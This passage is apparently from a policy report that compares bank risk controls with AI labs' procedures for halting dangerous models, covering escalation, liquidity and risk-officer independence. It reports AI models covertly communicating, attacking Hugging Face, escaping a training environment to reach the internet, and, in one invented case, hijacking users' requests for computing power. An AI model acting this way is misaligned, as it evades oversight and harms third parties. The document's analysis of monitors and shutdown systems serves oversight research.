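The escalation worked well for Goldman but less well for the customers who bought what it was selling. After cutting its exposure, Goldman went further and bet that the mortgage market would fall. Senate investigators criticised it in 2011 for selling mortgage investments to clients while betting against them, and it had paid $550 million in 2010 to settle regulators' charges over one such deal. Goldman needed buyers to take on the risk it was shedding, but a lab can halt a dangerous training run without passing the danger on to anyone.

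Credit Suisse responded much more slowly to much stronger warnings. Its client Archegos, a fund that managed one family's fortune, used the bank to make large bets on a few companies' shares. Archegos put up a deposit, called margin, that averaged only about 7.5 per cent of the size of many of these bets, so a moderate fall in prices could use it up. A 2021 report for the bank by the law firm Paul, Weiss reconstructs what happened. Credit Suisse had a $20 million limit on what it might lose if Archegos failed, but by the spring of 2020 its own estimate of that loss was more than ten times the limit.

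A Credit Suisse committee set up to oversee risky clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 and again in March 2021. Staff were supposed to get Archegos to accept margins that rose with the risk, but Archegos put off the calls and the bank kept trading with it. Between 11 and 19 March 2021 the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion, mostly gains on its bets, which the bank might have tried to offset with higher margins. Archegos defaulted a week later, and the bank lost about $5.5 billion. The bank's most senior executives learned the size of the exposure only in the week of the collapse.

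Paul, Weiss concluded that Credit Suisse's systems had identified the risk and that the people responsible had failed to act. The bank had a measurement, a limit and a committee, but nothing happened automatically when the position stayed over the limit. Each time someone agreed to wait for the client's answer, the position stayed open. At Goldman, a senior executive outside the mortgage business called in the traders, and they made a decision the same day.

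### OpenAI's path on paper

Warnings at OpenAI can come from software, staff or customers. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has a standard plan for safety incidents, in which a response team identifies their cause and scope and works to contain them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a process for making decisions about dangerous models. Staff test a model and report its abilities to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

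The advisory group can't stop anything by itself. OpenAI specifies that company leaders can decide without it and that it has no power to "filibuster". The same leaders choose its chair and appoint its members for one year at a time. A bank's chief risk officer is better protected, because the board has to approve their dismissal. In an emergency the group can use a fast track, but OpenAI's framework gives no deadline in hours or days.

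The framework has one much firmer rule, for models that reach the "Critical" level in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. For cyberattacks, this level closely matches tier 3 in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

The rule has limited legal backing. A Californian law can penalise OpenAI for breaking its newer Frontier Governance Framework, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's promises to state officials, points out that this framework contains no such promise to stop. The framework also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, whereas both of the company's pauses in 2026 concerned models still in development or testing.

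The board committee, which is part of the board of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI's business, seems to have used its powers. When the company restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured the committee's right to require safety measures, including halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that the company had not pushed back. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why, so it's hard to tell whether these were difficult decisions.

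Stopping an experiment also requires a faster response than delaying a release. The committee's directors work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Such a committee can review a release that is weeks away, but it can't respond to an alarm overnight. It therefore has to set the rules for a halt beforehand, and can then decide more slowly when to restart.

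Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano gave a subjective estimate of the risk that people catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI, putting it at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. Christiano doesn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and wants developers to strengthen their safeguards, slowing down where necessary. A director with that view seems more likely than most to vote for a halt, though one member can't order it alone.

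Anthropic's route is shorter. The Responsible Scaling Officer has made decisions jointly with the chief executive, which has given the officer more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve some Risk Reports. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a response plan, which goes to internal councils on AGI safety, responsibility or compliance. Councils bring in more points of view, but they are slow unless one person can act between meetings. None of the three companies gives a risk officer outside research and products clear authority to stop work, comparable to a bank CRO's authority over a trader.

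### Warnings before the July attack

OpenAI's escalation path failed badly before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Not For Private Gain compiled the sequence of events from the company's disclosures. In May, a team noticed that AI agents meant to work in isolation were communicating with each other, but the team did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a particular evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the server and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later.

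The agents then attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The monitors that read the models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, because complicated computer systems often behave strangely, usually for dull reasons. But Goldman's ten small losses were also ambiguous, and Goldman responded by getting senior people to look at everything together. At OpenAI, as at Credit Suisse, work continued unless somebody made a case for stopping it. The decision on 7 July is the most worrying, because OpenAI restarted after repairing the server, evidently without understanding what the agents had been doing.

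### The August slowdown

Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI paused its leading models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume.

A second trigger came on 7 August, when tests of an unreleased model called Astra produced strong results. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

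OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but agreed that the attack had made them more urgent (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Astra had not taken part in the attack. OpenAI has not said who decided on the slowdown, so outsiders can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it or whether the board committee had any part in it.

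It is unclear whether this was the halt that the Preparedness Framework required. Some outside experts thought the threshold might already have been crossed, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (July 2026). OpenAI took the more cautious course of acting on Astra before it was sure, but it did not stop all development. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new security rules while much of the rest stayed paused.

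The rule allows this because it lasts until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, and OpenAI writes the standard. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model became that capable. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was instead improvising the safeguards just as it needed them. A trading firm would have the same problem if it wrote its selling rules only after a trader had broken the limit, because the people writing the rules would know how much each version would cost them.

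On 18 August, OpenAI said its largest run would be on hold while staff did smaller-scale training, tested the safeguards and gathered more evidence that the models behaved as intended. The run restarted ten days later. OpenAI may have collected good evidence, but it had not published a standard for judging it.

The most useful change made pausing the expected response when people are unsure. In the new system, software examines a model's activity and is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the activity looks like a breach of an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Under this rule, the responders of 27 June would have had to show that it was safe to continue.

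### The September halt

The new rule soon had a real test. On 20 September a research model gained limited access to the internet from an environment that was supposed to prevent it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

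Detection had improved enormously since July, when OpenAI took a week to recognise its own models' attack, but acting on the alert had improved much less. A person saw the alert, and the work continued. If the alert counted as a likely breach of an important boundary, as seems fair, the August rule called for a pause within 30 minutes of the page. The actual stop came about two hours late. Staff may have believed that the automatic system had already stopped the run.

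OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until 1 October. TechSpot attributes the decision only to the company, so again the public doesn't know which of the bodies in the Preparedness Framework made it. OpenAI said that before resuming, it would confirm that its repairs worked and have testers attack them. It also decided to stop training the model involved and start a new run with better alignment training. This was stricter than only repairing the environment, because a model that has once looked for a way around a barrier may do so again, even if the barrier is stronger.

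OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further and argued that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as used in aviation and nuclear power, but called that an "aspirational north star". Work resumed three days later, so the guidelines can hardly have influenced that restart much. They would matter more next time if OpenAI made them binding.

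After the pause, OpenAI built a better system for stopping its models. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on 9 November, describes a central system that tracks its models' work across the company's research computers. Once someone decides to stop a job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it breaks down itself. The last feature addresses failures like the one in September, when a broken safeguard left the model running.

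The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, so the system shortens only the last part of the path from warning to halt. Replaying the September alert, assuming detection takes the full 15 minutes, shows the difference.

| How the halt happens | Time from the breach to the stop |
|---|---|
| As it happened in September | About 2 hours 50 minutes |
| Staff use the full 30 minutes, then order a halt through Control Room | About 45 minutes |
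| The alert itself orders the halt | Under 16 minutes |

The speed of a halt could matter a great deal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took more than 17,000 actions in a weekend, or about six a minute over 48 hours. At that pace, they would take about 180 more actions while staff spent 30 minutes deciding whether to stop them. By November, OpenAI had adopted automatic pauses for the clearest cases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the system now alerts security staff and pauses the work if a research model reaches the internet.

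The same article describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. OpenAI also said that it had delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to give itself time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment, and that they found weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't claim that its containment is escape-proof, so it still needs a quick way to stop a model that escapes.

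### False alarms

An alarm that stops work automatically will often stop it when nothing is wrong. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 jobs a day and has one real breach every 100 days. Its monitor catches 95 per cent of real breaches and wrongly flags one harmless job in 1,000. Over 100 days it will raise about 100 false alarms and one real alarm, so about 99 per cent of alarms will be false.

The lab may still do well to obey them all. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the harm that a halt prevents when it is, and *C* the cost of a halt, then halting is worthwhile when:

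p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If a halt costs $2 million and an unchecked breach does $1 billion of harm, the lab should halt whenever the chance of a real breach is above 0.2 per cent. Here that chance is just under 1 per cent. The lab would spend about $200 million on needless halts to prevent about $950 million of expected harm.

Giving staff half an hour to check, as OpenAI did in August, reduces the cost of false alarms. If staff can clear 90 of the 100 false alarms, the lab saves $180 million, but they might also clear a real one by mistake. On these invented numbers, the checks are worthwhile only if staff wrongly clear fewer than about one real breach in five (180 ÷ 950 is 19 per cent). If a breach would do $10 billion of harm, the limit falls to about one in fifty. Human judgment is therefore useful for minor alarms but hard to justify for the most serious ones, even if the staff have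 good judgment.

Staff who have seen 99 false alarms will expect the hundredth to be false too, so they get worse at catching real breaches. Telling them to stay alert won't fix this, but a lab can reduce the number of false alarms. It can also insert harmless simulated breaches, which give staff more alarms worth catching and let managers measure how many of the simulated breaches staff miss.

Toyota has long used a similar compromise in its factories. A worker who sees a fault pulls a cord, which calls a team leader. The line stops only if they can't fix the fault before the car reaches the end of that worker's station. Workers can pull the cord freely because most pulls cause little disruption, and nobody needs a manager's permission to stop the line if the fault remains.

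A lab is in some ways better placed than a bank to stop on weak evidence. A bank that sells after a false alarm has to find a buyer, accept the market price and perhaps buy back at a higher one. A lab can save a copy of a partly trained model and resume training later, although the pause still uses up staff time and computing power. These advantages apply only to work the lab controls. No one can recall a model whose weights are already public, and withdrawing one that hospitals or power companies rely on could itself do harm.

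### Easy to stop, hard to restart

Halts and restarts need different rules because people order them under different conditions. Whoever orders a halt has little time and little information, and a mistaken halt usually delays work by hours. There is time to gather evidence before a restart, but the person deciding will be under pressure from colleagues whose work has stopped. OpenAI restarted on 7 July after one team had repaired the visible damage, and the attack followed. So one person on duty should be able to order a halt, while a restart should require a written explanation of the cause and approval from at least two people, one of them from outside the research team.

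Making a job hard to restart can discourage people from stopping it. An engineer who knows that a halt will lead to two weeks of paperwork may well wait for better evidence. To reduce this problem, the lab can let staff restart the job themselves within the first few hours if they show that the alarm was false and record why. The stricter rules then apply only if the alarm was real or nobody can explain it.

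The table below illustrates how a lab might put this together. The times and roles are invented, except for the 30 minutes, which follow OpenAI's rule of August 2026. The default action is what happens if the time runs out before anyone decides.

| Trigger | Person told | Time allowed | Default action | Authority to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft limit: a model's test score comes close to a danger threshold | Lead researcher and risk owner | 2 working days | No larger training run of that model begins | Risk owner, after further tests |
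| A monitor flags a possible breach of a training environment | Safety and security staff on duty | 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false | The job stops | Both teams on duty if the alarm was false; otherwise the CRO |
| A model reaches an outside system it should not reach | Staff on duty, CRO and chief executive | None | The job and all similar jobs stop automatically | CRO and head of research together, after a written explanation and a new test |
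| Hard limit: the lab can't rule out that a model has crossed its highest danger threshold | CRO, chief executive and chair of the board's risk committee | 24 hours | Training of that model stops | Board's risk committee, on the CRO's advice |
| The same safeguard fails twice in 90 days | CRO and head of internal audit | 24 hours | All work that relies on the safeguard stops | Board's risk committee, after an audit |
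| An employee's written warning gets no answer | CRO | 3 working days | The warning goes to the board's risk committee | Board's risk committee, if it has stopped the work |

The first row corresponds to a trader's soft limit. Existing work continues, but the lab gets time to write the rules for the next level before a model reaches it, which OpenAI had not done for Astra. The fifth row covers patterns that nobody notices when a separate team handles each incident. The last row covers warnings from people, because people raised the May and June warnings at OpenAI and a system limited to automated alerts would have missed them.

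A lab could grant exceptions as a bank does, with a reason and an expiry date. It should not allow exceptions for the third row, where waiting for a signature would defeat the purpose. Each person in the second column also needs a deputy with the same authority, because breaches can happen outside office hours.

The lab then has to rehearse all of this, including what happens when an automatic step fails. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave safety drills a lower priority, in favour of continuous attacks on its safeguards by its own testers. Such attacks test whether a safeguard can contain a model, but not whether staff will notice within minutes that an automatic stop has failed and know how to stop the run by hand. To test that, a lab has to raise a false alarm on an ordinary night with the automatic stop switched off.

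## Liquidity: the staff, computing power and cash needed to stop

A lab that halts a model overnight still has to find out what went wrong, repair and retest the model, and give its customers something else to use in the meantime. If it lacks the people or the money for this, it will be tempted to restart too early. Banks plan for a similar problem, because a bank can own more than it owes and still fail if it can't pay the debts due today.

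Suppose a bank has $5 million in cash and $95 million in long-term loans, and owes its depositors $90 million. It is solvent, with $10 million to spare. One morning depositors ask for $30 million. The bank has to raise $25 million by selling loans, and buyers who know it is desperate offer 70 cents on the dollar. It must sell about $36 million of loans and loses about $11 million on them, which is more than it had to spare, so it becomes insolvent. If the depositors had waited, the borrowers might have repaid everything.

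Many banks got into trouble this way in 2007 despite having adequate capital, according to the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2013), which sets out the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR):

LCR = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 stressed days ≥ 100%

High-quality liquid assets are those a bank can turn into cash at once, at little or no loss, even in a crisis. Net cash outflows are the payments the bank expects to make minus those it expects to receive. The calculation assumes that during the 30 days some depositors withdraw their money, short-term lenders refuse to renew their loans and credit agencies downgrade the bank by three notches.

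Some assets would fetch less in a crisis, so the bank discounts their value by a percentage called a haircut. Cash and the safest government bonds count in full. Highly rated corporate bonds take a 15 per cent haircut, and some mortgage securities take 25 per cent. If a bank holds $60 million of government bonds and $40 million of corporate bonds, its liquid assets are worth 60 + 0.85 × 40 = $94 million. If it expects to pay out $150 million and receive $50 million, its net outflow is $100 million and its LCR is 94 per cent, below the 100 per cent minimum. In a crisis the bank is allowed to spend its reserve and fall below that minimum, since otherwise the reserve would be useless.

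The Basel Committee also restricts which assets count. They must be unencumbered, meaning the bank hasn't pledged them to anyone or set them aside to pay rent and salaries. The department that manages liquidity must be able to sell them at any time, and the bank should regularly sell a sample to prove that it can. Bonds issued by other banks don't count, because they would be hard to sell in a banking crisis. Each bank also needs a contingency funding plan, which sets out how it would cover a shortfall, including how it would borrow from the central bank.

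### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors, and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 41 per cent at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. SVB put much of the money into long-dated mortgage securities. These were unlikely to default, but their prices fell when interest rates rose in 2022.

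SVB's main capital ratio was 12 per cent at the end of 2022, above the 10 per cent average of its peers. The figure made the bank look stronger than it was, because accounting rules let it value most of its securities at roughly what it had paid, even though their prices had fallen, as long as it intended to keep them until they matured. If it needed to sell them sooner, it would have to recognise the losses.

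On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to ask for over $100 billion more on 10 March. The two sums together were about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. California's banking regulator closed SVB on the morning of 10 March. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days before it failed in 2008.

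The LCR did not yet apply to SVB. In its review of the collapse, the Federal Reserve estimated that under the rules in force before 2019, the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17 per cent short in February 2023. Even a bank that met the requirement exactly could not have paid out 85 per cent of its deposits in two days. The requirement might have helped more by forcing SVB to change course months earlier.

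From July 2022, SVB repeatedly failed its internal liquidity stress tests. Managers arranged more funding slowly and switched to less cautious assumptions, which made the shortfall look smaller. They had also changed assumptions in April 2022 to deal with a breach of the bank's interest rate limits, much as a new VaR model had given JPMorgan's traders more room under their risk limit. SVB's contingency funding plan was also weak, because the bank did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022 and had not made the arrangements it needed to borrow quickly. The Federal Reserve thinks better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

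SVB also had no chief risk officer from April to December 2022. The previous one left after supervisors and the bank had both concluded that the officer lacked the experience for a bank of that size. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* reports that a committee of senior risk officers ran the department in the meantime. Many of them were new, and in August they were still making their first assessments. Supervisors could have treated the vacancy as a breach of the rules but chose not to while the bank was searching for a successor.

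The vacancy probably made things worse, since a committee with many newcomers was less likely than an established chief risk officer to stop managers from softening the stress tests. But it can't have been the main cause, because SVB had been breaching its interest rate limits on and off since 2017, when it had a chief risk officer.

### What a lab would need in the first month

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a lab could respond when a released model turns out to be dangerous. It could block certain users, limit how much anyone can use the model, remove features, forbid high-stakes uses or shut the model down. These options work only while the lab controls access to the model. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) also recommends them, supported by continuous monitoring and thresholds for when to use them.

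The milder options need smaller reserves. A lab that only has to switch off its model's web browsing loses fewer customers than one that has to withdraw the whole model. But even a mild restriction can last a long time. In one hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a lab limits how often customers can use a model after criminals and political groups misuse it, and needs several months before it can lift the limit.

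The response team would include people from security, AI development, law, communications and the affected business units, as well as outside experts. Some of them have to be on duty at night, because staff who can only do routine work such as resetting passwords would take much longer to diagnose and stop an incident. In another invented case, a model starts giving many users irrelevant answers at 1 a.m. By 5 a.m. the team on duty concludes that somebody is hijacking customers' requests to do biological research. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down without asking. Investigators later discover that the model itself was hijacking the requests to get more computing power.

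A lab needs computing power at short notice to reproduce the fault, retrain or repair the model, and test whether the repair has caused new problems. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for re-releasing a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe, ideally with outside testers involved, and that testing also takes computing power. Withdrawing a model frees the computers that were serving it, which is an advantage over a bank, but it frees far fewer if an older model takes over the same customers.

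**A fallback model.** Customers in hospitals or power companies may need a replacement within minutes. They could go back to an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and O'Brien and colleagues propose that contracts require these customers to keep a backup. An older model may come from similar training and have the same fault, so it can be a poor reserve, just as another bank's bonds are for a bank. In the hijacking case, the lab also keeps its earlier models switched off until it knows whether they would behave the same way. An older model may also be unable to handle the longer requests that customers now send. The lab could check for such problems by moving a small share of customers to the older model every month and seeing what breaks, much as a bank test-sells some of its reserves.

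A lab that withdraws a model may owe refunds, and its contracts may promise a minimum uptime. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that these contracts include an exception for emergencies, so that the lab isn't pushed into restoring a dangerous model to avoid a breach. They also suggest calculating the cost of refunds before release. Withdrawal used to be easier. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either.

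OpenAI's reported finances give a rough idea of the cash involved. An article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu Xiaojie, 2026), cites reports that the company had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If OpenAI lost all its revenue for 30 days and its costs stayed the same, it would lose about $2.2 billion on top of the roughly $4 billion it was already losing every 30 days. Withdrawing a single model would cost much less, so a company on this scale could probably afford it while investors kept paying. But investors are most likely to hesitate just after a serious incident, so the lab should already have the cash and not count on raising it.

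### A coverage ratio for specialists

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that labs create or enlarge dedicated response teams, but they don't specify a minimum size. A lab could adapt the bank's formula to set one. The following figures are invented.

Suppose a serious incident would need 120 specialist-weeks within 30 days, or about 28 people working full-time. The lab has 60 specialist-weeks uncommitted and could move another 80 from other projects. It counts only half of those 80, a 50 per cent haircut, because the people reassigned have to hand over their own work and learn the details of the incident, and some won't be able to leave their projects at all.

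coverage = (60 + 0.5 × 80) ÷ 120 = 100 ÷ 120 ≈ 83%

The lab is 20 specialist-weeks short. It could keep about five more people free, or it could train and rehearse the people on other projects until it can count them at 75 per cent instead of 50. The second option would bring coverage to 100 per cent without hiring anyone, but the lab would need evidence from the rehearsals that the higher figure is right.

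Specialists are not interchangeable in the way that dollars are. The Basel Committee expects banks to be able to meet their needs in each currency, and a lab should likewise check each kind of expert separately. The same 120 weeks might break down like this:

| Speciality | Weeks needed | Uncommitted | Movable | Counted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 70 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 50% |
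| Model behaviour and training | 30 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 133% |
| Biology, law and communications | 20 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 125% |
| Total | 120 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 83% |

This lab has only half the security staff it needs, and its spare lawyers can't trace an intruder. It should hire security specialists or sign a contract that guarantees it time from an outside firm's specialists.

Reorganising can change a lab's coverage even if nobody leaves. Central team members with no product deadlines might count in full. If the lab moves them into product teams, as OpenAI reportedly did with its Preparedness staff in July 2026, they would count for less because the lab would have to pull them off other work. Moving 20 of the 60 uncommitted weeks in this way would cut coverage from 83 to 75 per cent.

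The 120-week figure is the easiest to manipulate. If managers decided that an incident would need only 100 weeks, coverage would rise to 100 per cent with the same staff. SVB did roughly this with its stress tests. Someone outside the research and product teams should therefore set the scenario and compare it with how much work real incidents took. The lab also needs a separate count for the first 24 hours, when only the people on duty can help. The LCR similarly doesn't cover a bank's needs within a single day.

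### From a pledge to a running cost at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured up to then, spread over four years. The team studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

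The pledge was for long-term research, so it would not have been an emergency reserve even if OpenAI had kept it. It also covered only the computing power the company had already secured, so the promised 20 per cent would be 5 per cent of the new total if OpenAI's computing power quadrupled. But the episode shows that a reserve can become unavailable when other teams want to use it. The Superalignment team had to ask for its share, whereas under the Basel Committee's rules a bank's head of liquidity can sell the reserve without asking the traders.

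In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its training and again moved resources, this time towards safety, Heath (2026) reported for Time in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Every training run and evaluation that gives tools to one of the more capable models has to use the company's new monitoring. The clearest figure is for the computing power this takes. According to Liu, OpenAI estimates it at about 20 per cent of the amount needed to run the monitored models, though this varies a lot between jobs.

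This 20 per cent is separate from the earlier one and is a share of the computing power used to run the monitored models. If those models took 30 per cent of a lab's computing power, monitoring them would take another 6 per cent. Monitoring uses this computing power continuously, so none of it is spare when an incident happens. It may still be the more dependable commitment, because a job that needs monitoring can't run without it, whereas a manager could refuse the Superalignment team computing power without disrupting the rest of the company.

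OpenAI also says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models set it back somewhat against competitors. It said so in a post of 30 November, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. The claim is plausible, since Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI slowed down in August.

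How much the pauses cost is harder to establish. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was over $11.5 billion, well ahead of OpenAI's, but that was before the pauses. Sam Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones, so any loss of customers would show up only later. Liu also quotes online commenters who suspected that labs might start citing safety to explain training runs that were going badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a lab was doing this, so OpenAI's own account of what a pause cost also calls for caution.

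### How far the comparison with banks holds

Keeping 10 per cent of a lab's computers idle would be very wasteful because, unlike a bank's reserve, they would earn nothing, and they would lose value as better chips come out. The lab can avoid most of this waste by filling its reserve with work that it can stop within an hour, such as low-priority experiments. Specialists in the reserve can likewise do research that has no deadline. This works only if the person managing the incident can interrupt the work without negotiating and nobody promises the results to a customer; otherwise the reserve is encumbered, meaning that other commitments tie it up.

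A lab that withdraws a model may permanently lose customers to rivals, just as SVB's depositors could move their money to other banks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that labs could insure one another against this, as shipowners do through protection and indemnity clubs. The club would cover part of what a lab lost by withdrawing a dangerous model. This would make withdrawals easier, but it could also make labs less careful before a release, since other members would pay part of the cost of a mistake. The club would need strict rules on who may join and when it pays.

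Shared rules on when to pause, which OpenAI proposed in its November post, would reduce the advantage that rivals gain when one lab pauses. But if every lab had to stop at the same threshold, all of them might need the same outside testers in the same month. Incidents can also cluster without such rules. In July 2026, while OpenAI was investigating the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into systems during safety tests. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. A lab that counts an outside firm's experts towards its coverage should therefore check how many other labs the firm has promised them to.

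When many banks need cash at once, a central bank can create as much as they need and lend it against good collateral, but nobody can train experienced virologists or security researchers in a week. Governments could lend some of theirs, and O'Brien and colleagues expect agencies such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help with certain incidents. But these agencies also have limited staff, and might need them to protect hospitals and power grids from the same incident. Labs could agree in advance to lend one another specialists, though they would have to decide how to protect their secrets, and the agreement would help least when several labs were in trouble at once.

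A lab's large advantage over a bank is that it can usually wait. A bank with 83 per cent of the cash it needs can't pay everyone and may fail that day, while a lab with 83 per cent of the specialists it needs can keep the model switched off and finish in 36 days instead of 30. With the mix of specialists in the table, the work would take 60 days, because the security work would go at half speed and the other experts couldn't speed it up. The lab would then need enough cash, and a good enough fallback model, to last 60 days. Waiting doesn't help if thieves have copied the model or if it is still running outside the lab's control. In those incidents a shortage of specialists is as urgent as a bank's shortage of cash, so the lab should size its security team for them.

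## Independence, pay and the evidence from banks

A risk department with good measurements, firm limits and enough specialists can still fail to reduce risk if its staff lack the standing to object or have reasons to keep quiet. American banks ran their risk departments in very different ways before 2008, which has let researchers compare how those banks did in the crisis.

### Stronger departments, smaller losses

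*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) scored 72 American bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. Four of the six items in its index concern the CRO: whether the company has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay, excluding shares and options, compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee includes an independent director with experience in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than the average bank's.

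Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure is tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5 per cent of days in a year, which is expected shortfall applied to the share price. Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11 per cent lower tail risk, so an average fall of 10 per cent on the worst days would be about 9 per cent instead. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the exact figures. They also initially found that banks with strong risk departments held fewer risky mortgage securities, but the link became statistically insignificant once they properly accounted for bank size.

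By 2008 every company in the sample had a CRO or somebody in a similar role, so having one can't explain why some did better than others that year. The CRO's rank varied much more. In 2009 fewer than half of the companies had a CRO among their five highest-paid executives.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined up to 372 American banks. Those whose CRO reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' funds) in 2007 and 2008 than those whose CRO reported to the chief executive. This is useful for an AI lab because a reporting line costs almost nothing to change. But both studies measure how shareholders fared. A bank can do well for its shareholders by passing its risks to others, as Goldman did with its mortgages, and a lab's worst risks already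 fall on the public.

### Careful banks may hire stronger risk managers

A cautious bank probably takes fewer risks and also gives its CRO more power, so it might have done just as well in 2008 with a weak CRO. Conversely, a bank that plans to take large risks may build a strong department to cope with them, and the department will then look useless in the data even if it prevents many losses.

Ellul and Yerramilli used the Russian financial crisis of 1998 to test whether banks adjust their risk departments to their risks. If they do, the banks with the worst losses in 1998 should have strengthened their departments most. They did not, and their departments scored lower than other banks' over the next eleven years. This suggests that some banks are persistently more careful than others, which makes it harder to give the risk department the credit.

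Comparing each bank with itself in different years removes the effect of any lasting differences in appetite for risk between banks. Ellul and Yerramilli did this for 1995 to 2010 and found that a higher score in one year was still followed by lower tail risk in the next. But a bank's appetite for risk can change. A new chief executive might sell risky assets and promote the CRO in the same month, and the sale alone could explain the lower risk. After further tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that such changes did not fully explain the result, though they consider the effect of these changes very hard to separate from the effect of risk management.

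### When the law forced banks to appoint one

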